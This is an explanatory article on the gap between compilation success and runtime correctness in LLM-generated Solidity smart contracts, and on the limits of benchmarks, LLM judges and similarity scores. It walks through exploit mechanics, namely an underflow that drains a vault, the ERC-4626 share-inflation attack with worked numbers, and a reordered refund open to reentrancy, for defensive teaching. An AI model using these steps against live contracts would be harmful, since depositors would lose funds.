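# Compilation success and runtime correctness in LLM-generated programs

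## What does a compiler check, and what does it leave unchecked?

A compiler translates source code, the text a programmer writes, into instructions that a machine can run. It also checks the text against the rules of the programming language, and produces nothing if the text breaks them. Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots and coding agents, now write a great deal of source code, and the simplest way to grade that code is to count how much of it compiles. This count, the compile rate, is easy to measure without knowing what the program is for, but it is a weak guide to what the program does when it runs. In *SolBehave*, Delvecchio, Fantazzini and colleagues (2026) had seven models rewrite the functions of 250 existing programs, then ran the new functions beside the old ones on automatically generated inputs. Fewer than a third of the rewritten functions that compiled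 matched the originals.

### Contracts, state and transactions

The 250 programs were smart contracts, which are programs stored at an address on a blockchain. A blockchain is a ledger of transactions that can only be added to, and many independent computers each keep a copy of it. These contracts run on the Ethereum blockchain and are written in Solidity, the most widely used language for smart contracts. A contract consists of functions, which are its code, and state, which is the data it keeps between calls, such as who owns what, who may administer the contract, and whether a sale is open. It can also hold money.

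A contract runs only when a sender submits a transaction, which calls one of its functions with particular arguments. The call's changes to the state become permanent if it succeeds and are undone if it reverts. Either way, the sender pays for gas, the unit Ethereum uses to price computation.

*Introduction to smart contracts*, a page of Ethereum's developer guide, includes a very small example contract for a cupcake vending machine. When deployed, the contract records the deployer as its owner and sets its stock to 100 cupcakes. The function `refill` adds to the stock, and `purchase` moves cupcakes to a buyer. Each function opens with guards, conditions that must hold before the state may change, which Solidity programmers usually write with `require`. `refill` requires the caller to be the owner, while `purchase` requires a payment of at least one ether (Ethereum's currency) per cupcake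 and enough stock to cover the order. A call that fails a guard reverts, and a state change that satisfies its guards is a legitimate state transition.

Nobody can edit the code at a deployed contract's address, but developers have found ways to upgrade contracts. Delvecchio and colleagues conclude that deployed contracts cannot be patched, which is fair for their benchmark because it excludes upgradeable contracts. The guide *Upgrading smart contracts* describes a popular method in which users call a proxy, a contract that holds the state and the money but none of the business rules. The proxy stores the address of a second contract, the logic contract, and runs that contract's code on the proxy's own data. To upgrade, the developers deploy a new logic contract and change the stored address. The old code remains on the blockchain, but calls to the proxy no longer reach it.

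Users must place additional trust in whoever controls the stored address, because that person can replace the rules under which they deposited their money. An attacker who gains control of the address can do the same. Some projects delay upgrades, which gives users time to leave but also slows urgent repairs. A new logic contract also does not reverse transactions made under the old one. *Testing smart contracts*, another page of the Ethereum guide, points out that a fault can be repaired only after someone discovers it, and an attacker may discover it first. Contracts are therefore better described as "hard to correct" than "immutable", and this difficulty is reason enough to examine them before deployment.

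### What the compiler establishes

The Solidity compiler first parses the text. Every bracket must close, every statement must end properly, and every construct must belong to the version of the language in use. It then resolves names, checking that each identifier refers to something the programmer has declared and that no two declarations clash. Next it checks types. Each value has a type, such as `address`, `bool` or `uint256` (a whole number between 0 and 2^256 − 1), and the compiler rejects an operation whose types do not fit, such as a call that supplies an address where the function expects a number. Plian's *Using the compiler*, a copy of a page from the Solidity manual, lists the errors for these three checks as ParserError, DeclarationError and TypeError, respectively.

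These categories cover nearly everything that goes wrong when an LLM's contract fails to compile. In *SolContractEval*, Ye, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave six models 124 contract-writing tasks and classified 985 error logs from the results. Parser errors made up 37.21 per cent, type errors 36.43 per cent and declaration errors 21.71 per cent. The most frequent mistake (22.48 per cent) was in how a contract triggers an event, a log entry that outside applications can read. Solidity introduced the keyword `emit` for this in version 0.4.21, and earlier code did without it. This mismatch between language versions, together with a similar one in the function that receives payments, accounted for about a quarter of all compilation failures. A contract can thus fail to compile for a reason that has little to do with its logic, and it can also compile when its logic is wrong, so the compile rate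 is an imperfect measure of a model's understanding.

The compiler also enforces visibility. A Solidity function is `external`, `public`, `internal` or `private`, and the *Contracts* chapter of the Solidity manual includes a small contract that does not compile because it calls a private and an internal function of another contract. The compiler checks for state-changing statements in functions labeled `view`, which are meant to leave the state unchanged.

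The visibility label `private` stops other contracts from reading a Solidity variable, but anyone who inspects the blockchain can still see its value. The label `public` lets anyone call a function. Solidity has no built-in administrator role, so a programmer who wants to reserve a function for the owner must write the check. The manual's example is a reusable guard named `onlyOwner`, which compares the sender of the call with a stored address. The function still compiles if the programmer forgets to attach the guard.

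The compiler also doesn't check most of what a contract's programmer intends. In the cupcake machine, deleting the first line of `refill` lets anyone add stock. The guard on `purchase` compares the payment with `amount * 1 ether`. Ethereum counts the payment in wei, the currency's smallest unit, and 10^18 wei make one ether. Without `* 1 ether`, the guard would compare wei with cupcakes. Both are whole numbers, so the contract would still compile, but a cupcake would cost one wei. The compiler doesn't check the order of calls either. An auction must refuse bids after closing time, and the sample auction in *Testing smart contracts* does so with a single `if` at the top of `bid`. Without that line, the code is still valid Solidity, but late bids go through.

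Programmers can have the compiler check some of this. The Solidity Team's *User Defined Value Types in Solidity* (2021) explains that a basic type specifies how a value is stored but not how to interpret it. A price and a quantity may therefore both have the type `uint128`, and a program can use one where it needs the other. Since Solidity 0.8.8, programmers can declare `Price` and `Quantity` as separate types, and the compiler then rejects an assignment from one to the other.

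Another example from the same announcement shows that the remedy is partial. It defines a type `UFixed` for numbers with 18 decimal places, along with two conversions from an ordinary integer. `wrap` keeps the stored digits, which turns 5 into 0.000000000000000005, while `toUFixed` keeps the value, so 5 stays 5. Both conversions have the same input and output types, so the compiler accepts either one, and a programmer or model that picks the wrong one introduces an error of a factor of 10^18.

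The compiler leaves even more unchecked when one contract calls another. It can check the function's name and argument types against a declared interface, but it cannot check what the code at the called address will do, since the address may not be known until run time. The Solidity manual's *Expressions and Control Structures* warns that the other contract's implementation may be arbitrary and may even call back into the first contract before the original call has finished.

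### A withdrawal without a guard

A vault that keeps money for many users illustrates how a fault in the handling of state passes compilation. Its withdrawal function might look like this:

```solidity
function withdraw(uint256 amount) external {
    require(balances[msg.sender] >= amount);
    unchecked { balances[msg.sender] -= amount; }
    token.transfer(msg.sender, amount);
}
```

Suppose a user has a balance of 100 and asks for 150. The guard in the second line compares 100 with 150, the condition fails, and the call reverts. The user still has 100 and the vault has paid nothing.

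Without the guard, the next line subtracts 150 from 100. The result, −50, is outside the range of `uint256`, so under unchecked arithmetic it wraps past zero to the top of the range. The new balance is 2^256 − 50, roughly a 1 followed by 77 zeros. The last line then pays out 150, of which 50 belonged to other users. The user's new balance also lets them withdraw everything else in the vault. The versions with and without the guard both have correct syntax, declared names and matching types.

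Delvecchio and colleagues introduce their benchmark with a toy vault of this kind. In their example, a model regenerates the functions `initialize` and `deposit` correctly but leaves the balance check out of `withdraw`, and the result compiles. The fault has also cost real money. Halborn's *Arithmetic Underflow and Overflow Vulnerabilities in Solidity* describes an attack on a contract known as PoWH, in which the attacker made an account's token balance underflow during a transfer. This gave the account 2^256 − 1 tokens, the largest number the type can hold, and the attacker used it to drain a large amount from the contract.

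Solidity has since made checked arithmetic the default (Solidity Team, *Solidity 0.8.0 Release Announcement*, 2020). An addition, subtraction or multiplication now makes the call revert if its result falls outside the range of its type. If the programmer omits both the guard and the word `unchecked`, subtracting 150 from 100 makes the call revert and the money stays where it is. The compiler inserts this range check without detecting that the guard is missing, and the check happens to stop the same call at run time.

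How much protection this gives depends on the version and on the programmer. Versions before 0.8.0 always wrap. Later versions wrap inside an `unchecked` block, which exists because some cryptographic routines need wrapping and because the checks use gas. *EIP-8219* (Ritzdorf, 2026), a proposal to build checked arithmetic into Ethereum itself, puts a checked addition at about 79 gas today, compared with 5 under the proposal. Developers therefore have an incentive to turn the checks off wherever they believe an overflow cannot occur, and generated code may well include `unchecked` blocks without that reasoning behind them.

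Solidity leaves two operations unchecked even in its default mode. Bit shifts, which some programmers use to multiply by powers of two, silently drop any bits that do not fit. Conversions from a larger integer type to a smaller one do the same, so converting 300 to the 8-bit type `uint8` gives 44. The Solidity Team considered checking such conversions but decided against it because it thought programmers might not expect a check.

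An overflow check only detects results outside a number's allowed range, so it would miss logic errors like these. If the programmer forgets to subtract a withdrawal from the balance, the vault pays 100, the balance stays at 100, and the user can repeat the call. If the guard uses `>` instead of `>=`, no user can withdraw their last unit.

### A deposit that earns too few shares

The next example contains no missing guard and no overflow. It concerns economic logic, the rules by which a program prices, credits, lends or pays out value. Many vaults invest their users' money and issue shares in return, much as an investment fund does, and ERC-4626 is the standard interface for such vaults on Ethereum. A new depositor receives

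shares = deposit × existing shares ÷ units already in the vault,

and since Solidity's integers have no fractions, the vault rounds the result down. Rounding down is the prudent choice, because rounding up would let newcomers take value from the existing holders.

The first depositor in an empty vault pays in 1 unit and receives 1 share. The same person then transfers 10,000 units directly to the vault's address, for which the vault issues no shares. A second depositor pays in 15,000 units. The formula gives 15,000 × 1 ÷ 10,001, or just under 1.5 shares, which the vault rounds down to 1.

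| Step | Units in the vault | Shares | Units per share |
|---|---|---|---|
| First depositor pays in 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| First depositor donates 10,000 | 10,001 | 1 | 10,001 |
| Second depositor pays in 15,000 | 25,001 | 2 | 12,500.5 |

The first depositor has spent 10,001 units and can redeem a share for 12,500. The gain of about 2,500 comes from the second depositor, who paid 15,000 for a share of the same value. A deposit below 10,001 units would have earned no share and gone entirely to the first depositor. More generally, according to OpenZeppelin's *ERC-4626*, the documentation of a widely used contract library, if the attacker deposits a0 and donates a1, a victim who deposits less than 1 + a1/a0 loses everything. Attackers typically wait until they see someone else's first deposit pending, then get their own two transactions in ahead of it.

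Every line of such a vault is type-correct and does what the programmer intended. The harm comes from the combination of a near-empty vault, a donation and a rounding rule. Zellic's *ERC-4626 inflation attack on Vault*, a finding from an audit of the Perennial protocol, classifies the fault as business logic and rates it critical in severity and high in likelihood.

Several defences exist, and OpenZeppelin's *A Novel Defense Against ERC4626 Inflation Attacks* compares them:

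- The vault can keep its own record of deposits and ignore direct transfers. This removes the risk completely, but it does not work with tokens that adjust their holders' balances by themselves, and donated tokens may get stuck.
- The vault can create "dead shares" at the first deposit, which nobody can ever redeem. The attack becomes less profitable without becoming impossible, and the early depositor bears the cost.
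- The project can make the first deposit itself and give it up for good, as Morpho does.
- Users can deposit through a router, an intermediary contract that can cancel a deposit if it would earn too few shares. They must then trust the router with permission to spend their tokens.
- The vault can add "virtual" shares and units to its calculation, which belong to nobody. OpenZeppelin chose this for its own library, together with an offset that divides shares more finely than the underlying token.

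For the last of these, using the same numbers with 1 virtual share and 1 virtual unit, the second depositor's 15,000 units earn 15,000 × 2 ÷ 10,002, which rounds down to 2 shares. The attacker's single share is then worth about 6,250 units, less than the 10,001 it cost, because the virtual share has absorbed part of the donation. The attack is no longer profitable, but the second depositor still loses about 2,500 units, so an attacker willing to take a loss can do almost as much damage as before. With an offset of three decimal places, the deposit earns 2,999 shares, the rounding costs the depositor about 1 unit, and the attacker loses about 5,000.

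Not every donation to a vault is hostile. In the forum thread *Address EIP-4626 inflation attacks with virtual shares and assets*, one participant defends donations as a useful feature, for example to pay rewards to all shareholders at once. The transfer of 10,000 units looks the same on the blockchain whether it is a reward or the first half of a theft.

### Why no general procedure decides correct behaviour

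To reject every program that would misbehave, a stricter compiler would first need a specification, a precise statement of the required behaviour that is separate from the source code. Nothing in the unguarded `withdraw`, for example, shows that a guard is required. Someone has to supply the specification, and for generated code there is often none beyond a prompt in ordinary language.

Even with a specification, a compiler could not always determine whether a program meets it. This follows from Rice's theorem, which the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. The theorem applies to properties of what a program does, rather than properties of its text. Unless all programs have such a property or none do, no procedure can correctly determine in finite time, for every program, whether the program has it.

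If a checker could always determine whether a program performs withdrawals correctly, it could also determine whether any given program P eventually stops. We could write a new program that runs P, discards the result, and then performs a correct withdrawal. The new program is correct if P stops and incorrect if P runs forever, because the withdrawal then never takes place. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can decide for every program whether it stops, so the checker cannot exist.

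The theorem applies only to a single procedure that must work for all programs. It is still possible to prove that one particular vault meets its specification, or to build tools that sometimes answer "don't know", raise some false alarms, or work only on programs in a restricted form. A type checker is one such tool. It always finishes because it enforces a simple rule about the program's text, but that rule also makes it reject some harmless programs.

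Smart contracts are in one respect an easier case, because every call must stop when its gas runs out. A contract's storage is also finite, so one could in principle check every case. Exhaustive checking is still infeasible in practice, because a function with two `uint256` arguments accepts 2^512 different inputs from each state.

### Other ways to check a program

Four methods go beyond the compiler's own checks, and they differ in what they need and in what they can show.

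Static analysis examines code for faults without running it, typically by looking for patterns that have caused trouble before. The training guide *Program Analysis* says it takes seconds and misses a moderate number of bugs. The guide also says the analyser Slither produces few false alarms, whereas *Testing smart contracts* warns that static analysers can produce too many.

Testing runs the program on chosen inputs and checks the results against a test oracle, which is whatever decides whether a result is right, such as an expected value. A test that requests 150 from a balance of 100 and expects a revert would fail on the unguarded vault, but a passing test shows nothing about untested inputs.

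Fuzzing runs the program on large numbers of automatically generated inputs to find failures, and many fuzzers favour inputs that reach new parts of the code. The tester still has to define what counts as a failure, often as the violation of an invariant, a property that must hold in every state the program can reach.

Formal verification proves mathematically that a program meets a written specification for all inputs, but a proof about the source code still relies on the compiler to translate that code faithfully. Solidity's *SMTChecker and Formal Verification* describes an optional formal verification tool in the Solidity compiler, the SMTChecker, which tries to prove that conditions marked with `assert` always hold.

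The choice of property to check matters as much as the method. A natural invariant for a vault is that it can pay all its depositors, and this holds throughout the share-rounding attack because 25,001 units back the two shares. The attack violates a different property, that a depositor can withdraw roughly what they put in immediately after depositing it.

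## What does a score given without running the code measure?

A compile rate does not measure whether a contract serves its purpose, so several research groups also grade the content of generated contracts. Grading a contract by running it requires a working build, a test blockchain and a test oracle, while reading it requires only the text. *CodeJudgeBench* (2025), a benchmark for LLMs that grade code, cites these lower requirements as the reason to judge code without running it. The grader can be a person, a formula that measures similarity to existing code, or another LLM, called an LLM judge.

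### A rubric for 9,000 contracts

For *SmartEval*, Goel, Capponi and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, write 9,000 Solidity contracts from plain-language descriptions. The descriptions come from FSM-SCG, a dataset that Luo, Lin and colleagues (2025) built for *Guiding LLM-based Smart Contract Generation with Finite State Machine*. Each entry contains a description, a contract and a finite state machine, which lists the contract's possible phases, the permitted moves between them and the guard, or condition, on each move. In a staking contract, where users lock up tokens to earn rewards, the phases might be "not started", "ongoing" and "ended", and a guard might allow deposits only while staking is ongoing.

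GPT-4o-mini also extracted the requirements from each description, audited the code for security faults, revised it if the audit found a fault of medium or higher severity, and graded the result. The grade is a weighted average of five marks out of 100. The model graded the dataset's original contracts the same way.

| Dimension | Weight | Generated contracts | Original contracts |
|---|---|---|---|
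| Functional completeness | 25% | 84.45 | 77.82 |
| Variable fidelity (names, types and use) | 15% | 84.62 | 79.13 |
| State machine correctness | 15% | 83.12 | 79.28 |
| Business logic fidelity | 35% | 76.73 | 66.41 |
| Code quality | 10% | 83.85 | 75.19 |
| Overall score | | 81.54 | 73.25 |

The researchers checked generated contracts with the compiler, and 86.54 per cent compiled. Business logic, which covers obligations, payments and deadlines, received the lowest score.

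Part of the score rewards vocabulary. If a description calls for N functions, and the contract has E of them under the exact name and S under a similar one, the mark for functional completeness is

50 × (10E + 7S) ÷ 10N + Q,

where Q, worth up to 50, is the grader's view of how well the functions work. A contract whose functions all have the right names therefore gets half the marks for completeness whatever those functions do.

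None of the five dimensions requires the contract to compile. The worked example in *SmartEval* is a staking contract that scores 87.3, a B, although its listed weaknesses include a compilation error. The grader also praises its "comprehensive input validation", citing a check that the amount is above zero. In the simplified listing, `withdraw` doesn't compare the amount with the user's stake, so it relies on Solidity 0.8's automatic range check to stop an overdraft.

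The scores fall as the task gets harder. Contracts with one to three functions and one or two states averaged 87.2, and 94.1 per cent of them compiled. Those with at least eight functions and five states averaged 71.8, and 73.2 per cent compiled. This decline is among the more credible results because the compile rate, which doesn't depend on the grader, also falls.

Among the 2,398 contracts graded C or below, the most common faults were logic omissions (35.3 per cent), such as a missing obligation or condition, and state-transition errors (23.4 per cent). These categories come mainly from the notes of the grader, GPT-4o-mini, so they leave out any fault it overlooked. They also leave out all faults in contracts graded A or B.

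### Three attempts at validation

As one of three checks on their method, Goel and colleagues had three doctoral researchers score 30 generated contracts with the same rubric, without seeing the automatic scores. The researchers' mean was 81.88, 0.34 points from the automatic mean of 81.54. However, the automatic mean covers all 9,000 contracts, not the same 30. Given the spread of the scores, the mean of a random sample of 30 would typically miss the overall mean by about 2.3 points, so a gap as small as 0.34 is partly luck. Two graders can also have equal averages while disagreeing about every contract, and the paper reports no contract-by-contract comparison. The researchers only read the contracts, so they could have missed the same faults as the model.

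Another check compared the LLM auditor with the static analyser Slither. When the auditor reported a category of vulnerability, such as missing input validation, Slither reported something in the same category 79.4 per cent of the time. This figure does not show how often the auditor missed a problem that Slither found. It also lacks a baseline for chance agreement. If Slither flagged input validation in 80 per cent of all contracts, an auditor that raised the same category at random would agree with it 80 per cent of the time. Slither averaged 6.4 findings per contract before revision, so coincidental matches were probably common. The comparison also covers only the security audit, not the rubric score.

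The last check was an ablation, an experiment that removes parts of a system to see what each contributes. It used the same 300 descriptions throughout.

| Set-up | Compile rate | Mean score |
|---|---|---|
| One plain request to the model | 49.3% | not graded |
| Extracted requirements, no audit or revision | 63.3% | 78.98 |
| Full process with revision switched off | 79.3% | 82.64 |
| Full process, up to one revision | 84.5% | 83.44 |
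| Full process, up to two revisions | 85.2% | 83.70 |

The process clearly helps the model write code that compiles. However, the experiment cannot validate the rubric, because the rubric is one of its two measures. The results also suggest that the score depends very little on whether a contract can run, since the compile rate rises by 21 points between the second and fourth rows while the score rises by less than five.

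The risk score that Luo and colleagues use has the opposite problem, because it treats a failure to compile as the worst security result. Their method has a model draft a state machine, write the contract from it, and then revise the contract in response to compiler errors and Slither warnings. With a small Llama model fine-tuned for the task, the compile rate rose from 36.9 to 95.1 per cent and the risk score fell by 68 per cent, from 7.44 to 2.36. The score multiplies the severity of each Slither finding by Slither's confidence in it, which gives at most 9, but a contract that fails to compile scores 10. If the published figures are plain averages over all contracts, most of the fall came from more contracts compiling, and the average among those that compiled fell only from about 3.1 to 2.0, or by roughly a third.

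Goel and colleagues acknowledge that none of their checks tests how a contract behaves when it runs. A contract may compile, pass the audit and still misbehave on particular sequences of calls. They consider this the most important gap for real deployment and propose to address it with tests derived from the state machines.

### Why did generated contracts outscore the originals?

The generated contracts scored 8.29 points higher than the originals overall and 10.32 points higher on business logic. Goel and colleagues describe the originals as expert-written and attribute the gap to style. They say a model implements a description literally, while an experienced developer merges functions or replaces an explicit list of phases with a simple flag to save gas. They concede that the rubric penalises such choices even when they are valid and often better. In the 300-contract experiment, where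 the grader gave credit for equivalent designs, the overall gap was 6.61 points and the originals scored higher on state machine correctness.

Luo and colleagues built the dataset from existing contracts on Etherscan, a website that publishes the source code of deployed contracts, and similar platforms. GPT-4o then wrote the descriptions and state machines from that code, so the original developers never worked from these descriptions. An accurate description should fit the code it came from, so when an original contract loses many marks for business logic, it is probably because the description is inaccurate or the grader is mistaken. Neither error would show that GPT-4o-mini writes better contracts than the original developers.

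Only 40.7 per cent of the originals in the 300-contract sample compiled, although a contract has to compile before anyone can deploy it. The most likely explanation is a mismatch of compiler versions, though Goel and colleagues did not test this. The dataset spans Solidity 0.4 to 0.8, and they compiled with 0.8. Most Solidity files begin with a line specifying which compiler versions they accept. As *Defining Smart Contract Defects on Ethereum* (2019) explains, `^0.4.25` accepts version 0.4.25 and later ones, but not 0.5.0. The *SmartEval* software rewrites this line to accept any version from 0.4.0 upwards, so an old contract could be compiled with a version that no longer supports its code.

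Solidity has changed enough between versions for this to matter. *Bridging Solidity Evolution Gaps* (2025) counts 131 major changes across 84 versions and finds that 71 per cent of them cause compilation errors. *An Empirical Study of Impact of Solidity Compiler Updates on Vulnerabilities* (2023) also notes that copies of a contract can fail to compile under a different version from the original's. Missing library files could also account for some of the failures. Compiling each original with the version it names would help separate the two causes. Until someone does this, the 40.7 per cent figure is poor evidence about the quality of the original code.

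### LLM judges against test results

LLM judges can be checked more directly on general software, because many benchmarks come with tests. In *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization*, Crupi, Tufano and colleagues (2025) asked eight models whether 1,405 Java and 1,281 Python functions were correct, then compared the answers with test results. They excluded problems whose tests a dummy function could pass. The best judge, GPT-4-turbo, accepted 72 per cent of the correct Java functions but also 50 per cent of the wrong ones. In Python, it accepted 46 per cent of the correct functions and 35 per cent of the wrong ones.

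Crupi and colleagues also report Cohen's kappa, which, unlike the Slither comparison, corrects for chance agreement. If two graders agree on a share p of cases and would agree on a share c by chance, kappa is (p − c) ÷ (1 − c), so chance-level agreement gives 0 and perfect agreement gives 1. GPT-4-turbo reached 0.21 for Java and 0.10 for Python.

These models are old, and current ones may well judge better, but prompt wording still affected a stronger judge in a more recent experiment. In *Bias in the Loop*, Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard (2026) asked models to pick the better of two candidates and changed only how the prompt presented them. On a task about generated tests, a GPT-based judge's accuracy fell from 77.46 to 62.51 per cent when the prompt contained a distraction; guessing would give about 50 per cent. *SmartEval* grades contracts one at a time, so the size of the effect may not carry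 over. Rewording its grading instructions and scoring the same contracts again would measure the effect on its scores.

LLM judges are still useful. In *LMR-BENCH* (2025), where agents reproduce code from research on language models, unit tests (tests of individual pieces of code) were the most accurate form of assessment and the LLM judge was the least accurate. The judge relied on similarity to a reference solution and could reject correct code that solved the problem differently. The paper nevertheless recommends using tests to assess correctness and the judge to assess how closely the code follows its instructions. *SmartEval*'s score is likewise best read as a measure of how fully a contract appears to cover its description.

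### Similar code that behaves differently

Another way to grade without execution is to measure how closely generated code resembles a human-written original. In *Beyond Code Similarity* (2025), Salzano, Scalabrino and colleagues compared this similarity with how the code behaves. They took 500 functions from real Solidity contracts and had four models generate each one from the short notice that tells users what it does. They measured similarity by converting the code into vectors and comparing them, with 1 as the maximum score. They then ran the original and generated functions on about a dozen inputs each and compared the return values and reverts.

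The models worked first from the notice alone and then with similar functions from other contracts as examples. The arrows show the change.

| Model | Mean similarity | Calls that match | Contracts that match on every call |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 0.68 → 0.69 | 20.8% → 29.0% | 8.5% → 19.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.67 → 0.84 | 25.6% → 37.0% | 9.1% → 13.8% |
| CodeLlama | 0.67 → 0.64 | 22.3% → 23.6% | 7.4% → 9.5% |
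| DeepSeek-Coder-v2 | 0.64 → 0.80 | 21.7% → 45.2% | 7.9% → 23.1% |

The paper's abstract reports that 20 to 26 per cent of generations behave identically to the originals without examples, but this range is the share of individual calls that matched. Only 7 to 9 per cent of contracts matched on every call. The models also rank differently by similarity than by behaviour. With examples, Gemini's code was the most similar to the originals, but a larger share of ChatGPT's contracts matched on every call.

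These percentages should be read with caution because only 198 of the 500 originals compiled after the researchers wrapped them in small contracts, and the number of testable generated contracts varied widely. Gemini's 9.1 per cent represents one contract out of 11. The comparison also counts some improvements as failures. For example, the original `setCurrentPrice` accepts a price of zero, while ChatGPT's version rejects it.

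The comparison can also miss real faults. The original `setMtdAmount` stores a new amount and then calls `updatePrices`. ChatGPT's version only stores the amount, so any prices that depend on it could go out of date. It also omits the original's check that the amount has changed. A test could detect that omission, because the call would no longer revert when the amount is unchanged. But the comparison would miss the missing price update, because the researchers did not compare the two contracts' resulting states.

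### The case for scoring without execution

In *Repository-Level Solidity Code Generation with Large Language Models*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that tests are too strict for larger tasks. Their benchmark, SolidityBench, pairs 5,470 contracts with descriptions, and a model has to write each contract from scratch. The contracts average 19 functions, and many import audited libraries or inherit code from other files. If a file is missing or a library has the wrong version, the contract doesn't compile and fails every test, even if its logic is sound. Chen and colleagues call this the compilation gap. Their objection is reasonable, because a test failure caused by a missing file doesn't show that the contract's logic is wrong.

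SolidityScore compares a generated contract with the original. A language model trained on Solidity turns every token (a word or symbol) into a vector that reflects its context. The formula pairs each token of the original with the most similar token anywhere in the generated contract, and the weighted average of these similarities is the recall, R. The same calculation with the two contracts swapped gives the precision, P. The score is 2PR ÷ (P + R), with a maximum of 1.

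To validate SolidityScore, the researchers had GPT-4 rename variables and restructure loops without changing what the code did. SolidityScore stayed at 92.4 out of 100, while BLEU, an older measure that counts shared sequences of tokens, dropped to 72.7. This shows that SolidityScore tolerates harmless changes. The experiment did not include harmful changes, so a measure that gave every contract 92 would have done equally well.

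Under this formula, small but harmful changes would probably lower the score only slightly. A balance guard has perhaps 15 tokens, and the average contract in SolidityBench has more than 1,700, so deleting the guard would lower an unweighted score by less than 0.01. Weighting may not increase the penalty much, because the weights are based on how rare each token is in the training contracts, and `require` is very common.

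The order of statements also matters. In an auction example from the same paper, the original code sets a bidder's balance to zero before sending the refund. One generated version contains nearly the same statements but sends the refund first, so a malicious recipient can call the function again and collect the refund repeatedly. The formula matches tokens wherever they occur, so the swap can affect the score only through small changes in the vectors.

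The paper's compilation results also weaken the argument from missing dependencies. After further training on SolidityBench, CodeLlama and Qwen2.5-Coder had similar scores (0.636 and 0.647), but 8.8 per cent of CodeLlama's contracts compiled, compared with 31.3 per cent of Qwen's. Syntax errors, which supplying the right library would not fix, caused 70.6 per cent of CodeLlama's failures. Even for Qwen, they caused 31.1 per cent of failures, more than missing dependencies and missing context combined (21.2 per cent).

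If missing dependencies are the problem, the benchmark can supply them. SolEval, an earlier Solidity benchmark, places each generated function in a complete project that already compiles, so it can run tests. Chen and colleagues object that this makes the task too easy because the model is given the contract's structure. But a benchmark could set the compiler version, install the libraries and list the available interfaces while leaving the model to write the whole contract. It could then report syntax errors, unresolved imports and failed tests separately, so that a missing file would no longer count as faulty logic. Chen and colleagues accept that static scores cannot capture runtime behaviour, and recommend that future benchmarks add fuzzing.

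## How far apart are compiling and behaving correctly?

In benchmarks that both compile and run generated contracts, the share of samples that compile but behave incorrectly varies widely. It is about 0.3% in SolBench and 45% in SolContractEval. The two benchmarks used different models, but they also differ in how much of a contract the model writes, which functions they include and how they test the result.

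### Compile@k and Pass@k

A language model can return different programs for the same request, so researchers often draw several samples per task. Compile@k is the chance that at least one of k samples compiles, and Pass@k is the chance that at least one passes all the tests. At k = 1, these are the success rates of a single attempt.

Both usually rely on a formula from HumanEval, a set of 164 Python problems that OpenAI published in 2021. Suppose a model writes n samples for a task and c of them succeed. Someone who picks k of the samples at random gets nothing that works only if all k come from the n − c failures. The chance of getting at least one success is therefore

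1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The benchmark's score is the average of this value over all tasks.

With 10 samples, of which 3 succeed, the HumanEval formula gives 1 − 7 ÷ 10 = 0.30 at k = 1 and 1 − 21 ÷ 252, or about 0.92, at k = 5. A more obvious method for k = 5 uses the observed success rate of 0.3 to calculate 1 − 0.7^5, which is about 0.83. Over many repetitions of the experiment, that method underestimates the true chance on average. The HumanEval formula is unbiased, meaning that its average equals the true chance.

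Scores at higher k are less useful for behaviour than for compilation. A developer with five samples can run the compiler on each and keep one that compiles, but needs tests to find one that behaves correctly. Without good tests, the developer gains little from a high Pass@5, and Pass@1 is the better guide.

Code that doesn't compile can't pass a test, so Pass@1 is never higher than Compile@1 on the same samples. The difference is the share of all samples that compile but fail the tests. Dividing Pass@1 by Compile@1 gives the share of compiling samples that pass, which allows a fairer comparison between models with different compile rates.

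### The original contract as a test oracle

Writing expected results by hand for thousands of functions would take a long time. When a task comes from a deployed contract, researchers can use the original code as the test oracle and check whether the generated code behaves the same way.

Differential fuzzing compares a generated function with the original on automatically generated inputs. The fuzzer deploys the original contract and a copy that contains the generated function, calls both with the same arguments, and reports any difference. Chen, Qin and colleagues (2025) used this method to build SolBench in *Towards Automated Smart Contract Generation*. The method needs no human testers or transaction history, so it suits very large collections of functions.

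The main difficulty with using a fuzzer to compare the original and generated contracts is that some code runs only when the contract is in a particular state. In a newly deployed token contract, for example, the accounts that the fuzzer uses may hold no tokens. Every attempt to transfer a positive amount then reverts in both versions, and the fuzzer never reaches the lines that move the tokens. It would therefore miss a generated `transfer` that credited the recipient twice.

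Ye and colleagues tested the generated contracts in SolContractEval by replaying real users' past transactions. For each contract, they collected the first 1,000 transactions from an archive node, a computer that stores the blockchain's past states. They deployed the generated contract on a local test network and submitted the same transactions in the same order, with the original senders, payments and block times. After each transaction, they compared the generated contract with the original on whether the call succeeded, what it returned, which events it triggered, and the values of key state variables. A contract passes only if all of these match.

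The order of the calls matters because later ones depend on earlier ones. For example, a user can't transfer tokens before receiving them, so splitting the history into separate tests would break many of the calls. Replaying the history in order tests the contract under realistic balances, permissions and sale phases that a fuzzer might not reach.

However, replay covers only situations that arose in those 1,000 transactions. If no early user of a vault tried to withdraw more than their balance, a generated `withdraw` without its balance check would match the original on every replayed call. Delvecchio and colleagues use generated inputs in *SolBehave* partly for this reason. Both methods also use the original as the standard for correctness, so they count a copied fault as a success.

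### Three benchmarks and their results

The table shows the best-known result from each of three benchmarks, all at k = 1. The last column is the share of compiling samples that pass.

| Benchmark | Model | Task | Compiles | Passes | Passes if it compiles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SolBench | GPT-5-mini | One function | 96.02% | 95.68% | 99.6% |
| SolContractEval | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Whole contract | 85.48% | 40.65% | 47.6% |
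| SolEval | DeepSeek-V3 | One function | 53.35% | 21.72% | 40.7% |

SolBench dates from March 2025, and its January 2026 revision contains 28,825 functions from real contracts. The model completes one function, and the rest of the contract stays as its developers wrote it. The result in the table is for prompts with about 4,000 tokens of context. Most failures come from missing context, such as a variable or interface that the function needed but the prompt did not include. The compiler catches many of these mistakes, which helps explain why so few samples compile and then fail.

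SolBench gives another reason to distrust text similarity. BLEU, which measures shared token sequences, had a correlation of only 0.26 to 0.41 with passing the tests, where 1 would be a perfect correlation.

In SolContractEval, the model receives the contract's state variables, constructor and function signatures, a description of each function, and the outside code the contract depends on. It then writes all the function bodies. For each of the six models, fewer than half of the contracts that compiled also passed, from 38 per cent for Qwen2.5-Coder to 49 per cent for GPT-4o.

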